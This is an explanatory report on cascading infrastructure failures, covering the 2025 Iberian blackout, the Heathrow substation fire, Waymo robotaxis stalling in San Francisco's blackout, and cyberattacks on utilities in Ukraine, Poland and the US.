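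Those plants ran at a fixed power factor, as Spanish rules then provided, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated. For example, a plant that generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power will absorb only 10 units when its output falls to 50 megawatts, whether the voltage is high or low. Absorbing less reactive power raises the voltage, so any reduction in output drives the voltage up.

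When the voltage gets too high, a generator's protection disconnects it to save the equipment. This also removes all the reactive power that the generator was absorbing, so the voltage rises further and disconnects the next generator. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence to the second:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
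| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |

The first and last rows of the table are only 24 seconds apart. Spain had more large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have absorbed reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the coils' capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of the coils minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and they had no time to reconnect them.

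The grid also had almost no voltage margin. Spain allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. This left a gap of at most five kilovolts between the highest permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. Portugal's limit of 420 kilovolts would have left at least 15. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected.

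Both countries' automatic defences worked as designed but failed to stop the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, explains that engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. FirstEnergy could have done roughly this in 2003. In Spain the problem was excess voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further by lightening the load on the lines.

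Responsibility for the blackout remains in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had always assumed in its daily planning that all generators would meet their legal obligations. The panel found that some conventional power stations had not provided the voltage control expected of them, though the rules set no financial penalty for this. Red Eléctrica denied wrongdoing, and the panel did not assign liability. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*). The panel's simulations largely support him. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more of the heavy spinning machinery found in conventional power stations would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the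 European grid. But the way wind and solar plants operated did contribute, and the rules could have required them to operate differently.

The panel found no single root cause for the blackout, which combined a cascade with a common-cause failure. The disconnections could cascade so fast because many plants had the same control mode and disconnected at similar voltages.

Restoring power took far longer than losing it. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators had to begin with the few that can start without it or bring in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to build up small working grids failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighbouring regions. Telephone links to some power stations and local network companies also failed. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), all the transmission grid's substations had power again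 by 4 a.m., and 99.95 percent of demand was being met by 7 a.m.

### Three supplies that could not replace one another

Heathrow, Europe's largest airport, closed on 21 March 2025 after a fire at the North Hyde substation cut off one of its three electricity supplies. The other two were still working. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, describes the fire and the airport's response.

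The fire most likely began when moisture caused a short circuit in a bushing, an insulated connector that carries current into a transformer. An oil sample had revealed the moisture in July 2018. The guidance of the owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, classed such a reading as a sign of "an imminent fault" and called for replacement. The company recorded the reading but did not act on it. It also put off the transformer's basic maintenance several times, twice because faults in other equipment at North Hyde or nearby meant this transformer had to stay in service. The maintenance would not have included a new oil sample, but it would have been an opportunity to take one. The company scored the transformer's wear at only 12.7 out of 100, but the score excluded the bushings because they are replaceable parts.

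North Hyde had three transformers, one of them a spare. When a faulty transformer disconnected at 11:21 p.m. on 20 March, the spare took over at once and no customer lost power. But the faulty transformer was on fire, and it stood next to the other working one with no fire barrier between them, because the site was older than the standards that call for barriers or distance. After 28 minutes, the fire had damaged the second transformer so much that its protection system disconnected it. The spare stood more than 30 metres away, but it had joined the second transformer's circuit when it switched on, so it lost its connection too, and more than 71,000 customers lost power.

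Heathrow's three supplies each served a different part of the airport, and the one that failed also powered some systems that the whole airport needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each supply fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. If any one of them can run the whole airport, the airport loses all power on one day in a billion. If the airport needs all three, it has to close on about three days in 1,000, three times as often as with one equally reliable supply. Heathrow was between these two cases, because its engineers could move the affected areas to the other supplies, but only slowly.

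The supplies were kept apart because a fault on the public grid could otherwise send damaging currents through the airport's own cables. Engineers therefore had to switch by hand, and Heathrow's plan allowed 10 to 12 hours for this. They started at 2 a.m., worked through around 300 small substations, and restored power to all terminals by 10:56 a.m. and to the rest of the network by 2:23 p.m. Backup generators kept the runways and essential safety systems working throughout. Safety checks followed before passengers could return. IET's *Heathrow blackout traced to long standing unaddressed substation fault* puts the number of cancelled flights at more than 1,300. The UK government's response to the investigation, *NESO’s North Hyde report*, says the effects on aviation lasted for days.

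Heathrow knew that losing one power supply would stop its operations, but thought such a loss unlikely because it expected the public grid to be reliable. The companies that ran the grid knew that North Hyde supplied Heathrow, but told NESO they had not known how losing that supply would affect the airport.

### Do national lists miss the suppliers that matter?

Governments keep lists of critical infrastructure partly to find dependencies like this one. In *Mass Criticality*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan argues that Britain's approach is still geared towards utilities and physical assets. He says it does not adequately capture the risk from a few digital suppliers that hospitals, banks and government offices all depend on.

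His examples include CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites. On 18 November 2025 an automatically generated configuration file crashed Cloudflare's systems and made X, ChatGPT and Spotify unavailable. On 5 December Cloudflare caused another disruption while rushing to protect its customers, as CrowdStrike had done. Its protection against a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, triggered an old bug in Cloudflare's own software and disrupted about 28 percent of its traffic.

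Tuncdogan is only partly right about the lists. Britain's 13 critical sectors include communications and finance as well as energy and water. Its definition of critical infrastructure covers systems, networks and processes as well as physical facilities, and does not exclude cloud providers. The government treats the list of critical operators as highly sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check which digital suppliers are on it. Tuncdogan mentions a partial exception in finance, where a legal framework for "critical third parties" addresses the risk that a technology supplier's failure could threaten the whole sector.

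His case is stronger as an argument about dependencies than as one about which names are on a list. The government began collecting data on the links between sectors in 2020. When NESO reported in June 2025, officials had not yet assessed how a failure in one sector would affect the others, and nobody knew how long that would take, partly because it relied on voluntary contributions from operators. The gap extended beyond digital suppliers. Energy is on the list, but electricity network companies were not told which of their customers were critical. No cross-sector rule required critical operators to keep working through a power cut.

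Adding AWS or Cloudflare to a British list would therefore achieve little by itself. The list would have limited force over a database in Virginia. Even in Britain, the owner of North Hyde left a recorded warning unaddressed for more than six years, although the substation belonged to a listed sector.

Tuncdogan also recommends running backup systems on a different cloud platform or operating system. Events in 2024 give this some support. Months before the July crash, a separate problem with CrowdStrike's software disabled servers running certain versions of Linux but did not affect Windows machines. An organisation that used both systems could have kept some computers running each time, though this would have helped only if those computers could take over the work of the others.

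He also proposes regular exercises that assume the loss of a major digital supplier. Heathrow had a written plan for losing one of its electricity supplies and had rehearsed other kinds of power cut, but NESO found no evidence that it had ever rehearsed that scenario.

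## How can a whole fleet of vehicles stop at once?

A substation fire closed Heathrow by cutting power to part of the airport. Nine months later, a substation fire in San Francisco stranded driverless taxis even though they ran on their own batteries and their motors and brakes worked. The cars' software followed a cautious rule that works well for a single car, but so many cars followed it that evening that they blocked streets, buses and an ambulance.

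### A stop that suits one car

Driverless cars are usually designed to stop when they meet a situation that their software can't handle. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A car might enter this state because a sensor fails, it loses a connection that it needs, or its software can't interpret the road with enough confidence. This fail-safe design depends on a stopped car being harmless, which is mostly true for one car on a quiet street, because other drivers can go around it.

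How safe a stop is depends on where it happens. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that merely pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs to a lower level of automation, at which a person must be ready to take over.

Some cars also send a question to a person before they proceed. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs "remote assistants" to answer these questions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond to specific requests but don't drive the cars or monitor them continuously, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. The car waits where it is until an answer comes. A few seconds' wait at an intersection does no harm, but a car that waits ten minutes in the middle of the road has in effect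 broken down.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

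In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city noticed problems earlier than that. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met another stalled car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of the crews even though the city had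 twice told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

Waymo had a telephone hotline for such cases. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline, which was the backup for cars that remote assistants could not move, therefore failed from the same cause as remote assistance. The blackout had also caused more emergencies than usual, and the fire department received 58 percent more calls over 24 hours than on an average day. Such calls during outages include reports of people stuck in lifts.

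The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. In December the mayor again had to contact the company himself.

Most of the city's reports of blocked streets date from between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension didn't immediately clear the streets because Waymo let passengers already on board finish their trips, and empty cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, which could mean crossing more dark intersections. Some of the cars also blocked one another.

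### How many cars stopped

At a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it published the main figures in its filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. At the hearing on 2 March, at least 63 manual retrievals were reported.

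There were over 1,500 stops among 829 robotaxis, an average of just under two per car. SFCTA's summary of the hearing mistakenly reports the number of stops as the number of stalled cars.

The count of 1,593 probably overstates how often dark signals held up the cars. It includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and some of the cars retrieved by hand were parked out of the way. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times as much. SFMTA has no access to the durations or locations of the stops, which Waymo treats as confidential.

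The agency recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these figures are too low because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also concedes that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

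Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made at least three quarters of their 7,000 crossings without a long wait. That is reasonable for a single car facing an unusual problem, but the remaining cases all needed help from the same group of people.

### A queue for help

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a group can become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. One assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so all 20 can answer 2,400. If each car sends one request an hour, the assistants receive 800, a third of what they can handle. Almost no car has to wait for a free assistant, and about seven cars are stopped at any moment.

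Now suppose the lights go out and each car sends ten requests per hour of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 8,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the assistants can answer, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still driving send 2,400 requests an hour, the most the assistants can answer. At that point, 240 cars are driving and 560 are standing still.

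| Requests per car per hour of driving | Assistants | Cars standing still | Average stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 7 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 560 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 40 | 320 | 4 minutes |

When requests increase tenfold, the number of stopped cars increases about eightyfold, and about 450 cars stop within ten minutes. A manager who had watched requests double from one an hour to two would have seen almost no increase in waiting and might have concluded that there was plenty of capacity.

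If requests then fell back to one an hour, this queue would clear in about 18 minutes. A real queue would probably take longer, because stopped cars cause traffic jams and the jams cause more stops. Smith adds that managing the queue poorly can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. For example, if one car is blocking another, helping the blocked car first is useless.

The ratio in the example is close to Waymo's actual ratio. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They serve all of its cities, so San Francisco could presumably draw on more than its share of them during the blackout. But this sharing also means that a blackout in one city could slow responses to cars in another.

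### More staff or fewer questions

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make companies keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, the Cyprus Mail reported. She and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a much harder test than a blackout.

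William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to act without the extra check (Mass Transit, 2026).

The queue example supports Riggs's view for this type of event. Doubling the number of assistants still leaves 320 cars standing, while cutting requests to two an hour leaves 13. But the cars request confirmation because their software might misjudge an intersection, and without the check some of those mistakes would go uncorrected. Extra staff could also help with unforeseen surges, whereas a software change removes only the requests its designers anticipated.

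Waymo has mostly chosen to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and the rule had worked during smaller outages. Since December it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a company manager told the hearing that cars in a marked region need no confirmation at dark signals.

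This should help in the next blackout, but a signal that changes the behaviour of every car in a region is also a new common cause of failure. If someone sends the signal by mistake, or an intruder gains control of it, every car that receives it is affected.

Other events can still stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. As the crowd left, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and held up some people for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. The industry uses the term "edge cases" for situations too unusual to have been programmed for. In a letter that month, a federal regulator objected that emergency scenes are not rare enough to count as edge cases.

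San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. The city is also concerned about future vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, because police and firefighters have moved many stalled cars by getting in and driving them. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) points out that a vehicle without these controls would have to be towed, which would be far harder if a whole fleet had stopped or an earthquake had damaged the roads.

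### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The cars in San Francisco stopped during a blackout. Many driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, also stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, but no comparable event was reported there.

Late on 31 March, the police received reports that numerous Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The police attributed this to a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation. Passengers got out safely and nobody was injured.

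Other details came from less formal sources. The figure of at least 100 cars is from a traffic police officer in a video published by the Chinese news outlet The Paper. He said passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours, though they may have been afraid to get out rather than locked in.

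So many simultaneous stops suggest a common cause, such as a faulty update or a lost connection to Baidu's central computers, but the police named neither in their statement. If the connection is lost, a car that can find a safe place to park using only its own sensors and computer will pull over to the kerb, but one that needs instructions from a data centre may make its minimal risk stop in its lane. That puts even the passengers at risk, because they have to choose between staying in the car and walking through traffic.

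### Floods and planned stops

On 18 November 2026 San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the forecast and put fewer cars on the road, but it still had to suspend service shortly after 11 a.m., according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor said at least five cars had got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger described half an hour of failed attempts before staff remotely moved her car into the right-hand lane.

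Earlier that year, in May, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas, and it then tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. The cars had been too cautious at dark traffic lights and not cautious enough near water. Human drivers make both mistakes too, but each driver sets their own threshold for caution. When thousands of cars run the same software, an engineer can change that threshold for all of them at once.

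Five days after the November flood, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service again, this time before the next storm arrived. The company and the mayor's office had discussed the forecast for several days, and the pause began at 4 a.m. on a Monday (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). People who relied on the taxis still lost the service, but the cars were not left standing at intersections.

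Aviation depends on planned stops of this kind, because an airliner can't halt in flight when its software becomes uncertain. When Airbus recalled software in its A320 family in November 2025, airlines could correct it while the aircraft were on the ground. A recall can still disrupt travel when many airlines fly the same model, but it doesn't strand aircraft where they endanger anyone. An orderly stop needs enough warning and somewhere to put the vehicles, and on 20 December Waymo was short of both. It had begun sending cars back to its depot at about 3 p.m., partly because its own facilities had lost power.

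### What a crash record leaves out

Waymo answers criticism of its stoppages by pointing to its safety record. At the March hearing, its representative said that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By July the company was claiming 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, without limiting the figure to San Francisco. If the company's own figures are even roughly right, the cars prevent a lot of suffering, which might outweigh the harm of an occasional traffic jam.

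But a crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so it doesn't count a car that blocks Grant Avenue while a building burns. The harm falls on people waiting for a fire engine or an ambulance, and crash statistics don't include them.

The crash rate is an average, so it also doesn't show whether failures happen all at once. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so even if the statistics did include blocked ambulances, one evening of blockages in one city would barely change them. During an earthquake, when many people need the roads and tow trucks at once, the same blockages could lead to deaths.

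A crash rate per mile also does not reflect the size of the fleet. If Waymo doubled its fleet in San Francisco, the rate could stay the same, but the next event that stopped all the cars would leave twice as many standing in the same streets.

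## What can attackers do to automated infrastructure and logistics?

An attacker can choose which part fails and when, whereas nobody planned the transformer fire near Heathrow or the failure of San Francisco's traffic lights one evening. Failure rates measured in normal operation therefore put no upper limit on the damage an attack can do. Since 2015 attackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine, stopped a turbine at a Polish heating plant and shut down a water plant in Minnesota. Most of these stoppages were short, and experts disagree about whether a much worse attack is coming soon.

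### Choosing the part and the moment

Suppose a water company runs 1,000 pumping stations, of which 999 serve 100 people each and one serves 100,000. A random breakdown cuts off about 200 people on average, because it nearly always hits a small station. An attacker who knows the network targets the large one and cuts off 500 times as many. In the same way, the hubs that help a network survive random damage become its weak points when someone attacks them deliberately.

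Attackers can also choose when to cause a failure. Suppose either of two plants can heat a city alone, each is out of order on one day in 1,000, and losing both is dangerous only on the ten coldest days of the year. If the plants fail independently, both are out on one of those days about once in 100,000 years. An attacker with access to both plants can wait for one of those days and shut them down together.

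Real attackers fall short of this ideal because they rarely know a network perfectly or have access to all of it. It is therefore more useful for defenders to ask how much an intruder can reach from one entry point than how often the equipment breaks.

### Ways in

Intruders often get in through basic security lapses, without needing an unknown flaw or great skill. According to Hammer's blog post *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which draws on official records, every confirmed incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility came through an "open door", such as a shared password or a remote login left on. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed their factory passwords, and others had left former employees' accounts open.

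The attack surface of automated control includes several kinds of connection, most of which exist for good reasons:

- Operators, manufacturers and contractors log in remotely to run or repair equipment, and anyone who obtains their passwords can do the same.
- Some owners connect controllers directly to the internet, where strangers can find them by scanning.
- Suppliers deliver updates that their customers' computers trust. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread through an update of a Ukrainian accounting program.
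- Companies join their office networks to their operational technology. In February 2020 ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, spread from a US gas company's office network to its control network and encrypted the screens that operators watch. It never touched the controllers.
- Cars have mobile data connections. In 2015 two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep while it was being driven, and the manufacturer recalled the affected models.

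The Jeep experiment involved one car and a driver who had agreed to take part. But many other cars shared the flawed design, so the recall had to cover all of them.

Firewalls and separate networks reduce the number of these routes, but some must stay open. For example, an engineer's computer must be able to reprogram the controllers. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* points out that an intruder who takes over that computer can use a route the plant created for maintenance.

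### Three power companies in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The three attacks began within half an hour of one another. The outages lasted several hours and were the first publicly acknowledged power cuts caused by a cyberattack. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study by the North American power industry's security centre and a training institute, reconstructs the attacks.

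The attackers had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier through infected email attachments. They stole passwords and used them to reach the control networks. On the day of the attack, they locked the operators out of their own workstations and used the ordinary control software to open circuit breakers at at least 27 substations. The malicious programs they had installed gave them access and slowed the repair, but did not themselves cause the outage.

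The attackers put much of their effort into causing that delay. They erased computers and destroyed the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even after recovering their workstations. They also arranged for the backup power to fail in at least one company's own buildings, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. An accident would have been very unlikely to disable so many separate safeguards at once.

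The companies restored power by switching to manual operation, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's overall power system as low because the outage was short and affected only a small share of consumers. The three companies probably considered the effect more serious.

The companies used three different systems for managing their grids, and the attackers learned to operate all three. This diversity presumably lengthened their preparation but did not prevent the attack. All the companies were highly automated, so someone at one workstation could open breakers at many substations.

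A second attack in December 2016 cut power to part of Kyiv for roughly an hour. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) examines the malware that the attackers reportedly used.

### Wind farms and heating plants in Poland

On 29 December 2025, ten years after the first attack in Ukraine, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce heat and electricity in Poland. The country had low temperatures and snowstorms at the time. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. Analysts linked them to a Russian-aligned group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

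At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that grid operators use to monitor and control each site. At most of the farms, they installed corrupted software that made these devices restart endlessly, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file had accidentally done to Windows computers. The grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. It adds that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

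The farms shared weaknesses that a map of the grid would not show. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. Many devices also still had their factory passwords. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived.

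The larger of the two heating plants serves nearly half a million customers. Intruders stole information from its network for months, then tried to erase the data on its computers. Security software detected and blocked the attempt. CrowdStrike's Falcon is the same kind of software, so a company that removed such programs to avoid another outage like that of July 2024 would lose this protection.

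The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and its case took more than three months to solve. At about 7 a.m., its steam turbine and process water treatment system stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the other attacks. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the intruders back to one of the wind farms.

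The wind farm and the heating plant did not depend on each other, but both communicated with the same grid operator over a private mobile network. The operator had restricted data exchange between its own systems and such sites, which made it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to attack the operator. But devices on the network could still reach one another, and one device at the heating plant, which was connected to the plant's control systems, still had its factory password. The private network linked two otherwise independent sites, as the bridge in the earlier example linked the power line and the fibre-optic cable that ran under it. CERT Polska's surveys indicated that many Polish organisations had configured their networks in the same way.

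The intruders spent about a week exploring the plant before they stopped its controllers and locked them with a password. They still failed to connect to some of the motor drives because they looked for them in the wrong place. Staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs at about 7:30 a.m., more than two and a half hours before the intruders left. No customer lost heat or electricity, but the reset erased the controllers' records of the attack.

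### Water systems and a small power plant in 2026

The American cases of 2026 used simpler methods against many more targets. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting internet-connected controllers since at least March. The victims included local governments, water systems and energy companies. An earlier campaign, begun in November 2023, had compromised at least 75 devices from a single manufacturer. The new campaign also targeted products from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens, so buying a different brand did little to protect owners who left their controllers exposed to the internet.

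In late July attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota within two days. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that the attack shut down Braham's well and treatment plant until operators restored them, while Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost automated controls or communications but kept operating by hand. On 28 July ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) reported that residents had not been asked to change their drinking habits. Michigan then disclosed attacks on nine of its own systems, and an official said all nine were operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

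Utilities elsewhere told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure after intruders locked them out of their controllers by changing the passwords and network addresses, according to Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026). *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities had told customers to boil their water. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so an attacker can make tap water unsafe by stopping the pumps, without knowing anything about the chemicals in the treatment plant.

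Attackers had caused a smaller flood in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024. According to Hammer, they guessed the password of a control screen, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. This was much like the overflow imagined at the beginning, and it also did no lasting harm.

A small British power plant stopped for four days around the time of the Minnesota attacks. Zorz (2026) reported in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that Iranian hackers were suspected. The government has not identified the plant. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* cites a Telegraph report in which a government source called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far below the size at which generators must report attacks.

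That is reassuring about one plant, but the grid increasingly relies on many small ones, as Martin Riley of the security firm Bridewell points out in ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*. For example, 200 hypothetical plants of 10 megawatts each would together supply 2,000 megawatts, though none of them matters alone. Spain lost about that much just before its 2025 blackout, although a grid with more voltage margin might well survive such a loss. A reporting threshold that applies to each plant separately will miss a weakness that all 200 share.

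It also isn't public whether the intruders reached the British plant's controls or the owner disconnected it as a precaution. The plant's four-day shutdown could mean that attackers can disable generators, or only that owners can't quickly tell whether their generators are safe to run.

### Stopping a business whose machines still work

Criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware in May 2021, in one of the most disruptive attacks on record. The company itself stopped the pipeline, although its pumps had not broken down. The insurer Allianz Commercial's article *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) describes panic buying and fuel shortages on the US East Coast. A company that doesn't know how far intruders have got into its systems may reasonably prefer a planned stop to the risk of keeping fuel flowing.

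Logistics is especially exposed to this kind of stoppage because it depends on records. A crane can still lift a container when the office computers are down, but a port can't release the container if nobody knows what is in it or where it should go. In 2017, NotPetya erased computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and disrupted its port terminals in several countries, although the ships and cranes were undamaged. The attack was aimed mainly at Ukraine, so much of the damage to world shipping was a side effect.

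In September 2025 an attack on check-in software supplied by Collins Aerospace delayed passengers at several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Staff checked people in by hand, which was slow but kept many flights going. As in the substation fire six months earlier, Heathrow depended on a supplier it did not control, but this time other airports depended on the same one.

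In the same autumn, ransomware stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for over a month. According to Allianz Commercial, the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations that supply the company or sell its cars, and it contributed to a 30 percent fall in British car production in October. A supplier whose own computers still worked could lose its main customer. The disruption spread through orders and payments, so spare machines would not have helped.

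An attack on office systems doesn't always stop the physical service. On 1 September 2026 intruders encrypted the business computers of Stadtwerke Landsberg, a municipal utility in Germany, and cut off its email and landlines. TD World's *Cyberattack on German Public Utility Highlights Broader Resiliency Landscape* (2026) reported that the electricity supply continued. Pumps and transformers can run for a while when a utility can't send invoices, but a car factory soon stops if it can't order parts.

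### How near is physical catastrophe?

No cyberattack is publicly known to have killed many people or destroyed a large plant. Some security specialists think this is about to change. Others think it reflects how hard such attacks are to carry out, because intruders can stop a machine much more easily than they can make it destroy itself.

The US agencies' warning about Iran-linked attacks is among the best evidence that the danger is close. In a July 2026 update, the agencies reported that changes to the controllers' programs had disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. In one case, the attackers overrode only the parts of the program that kept the process within safe limits and left the rest working. An operator who looked at that plant's output would have seen little wrong. FirstEnergy's operators were in a similar position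 in 2003 after their alarm software failed by accident.

In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tampered with its safety controllers, a separate system whose only task is to shut down the process before it becomes dangerous. Attackers have little reason to target such a system except to prepare for physical harm or to stop the plant. Some states also seem to be preparing for future attacks. According to Hammer, US agencies reported in February 2024 that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

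Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that the damage has been limited. At the Saudi plant, the safety system detected a fault and shut the process down, as designed. The Iranian campaign disrupted operations and caused financial losses in a few cases, but the agencies documented no catastrophic failure. Hammer's review found no cyberattack that had blacked out the US grid, taken control of a gas pipeline or delivered contaminated water to an American tap. The boil-water notices of July 2026 come closest to an exception, but utilities issue such notices as a precaution.

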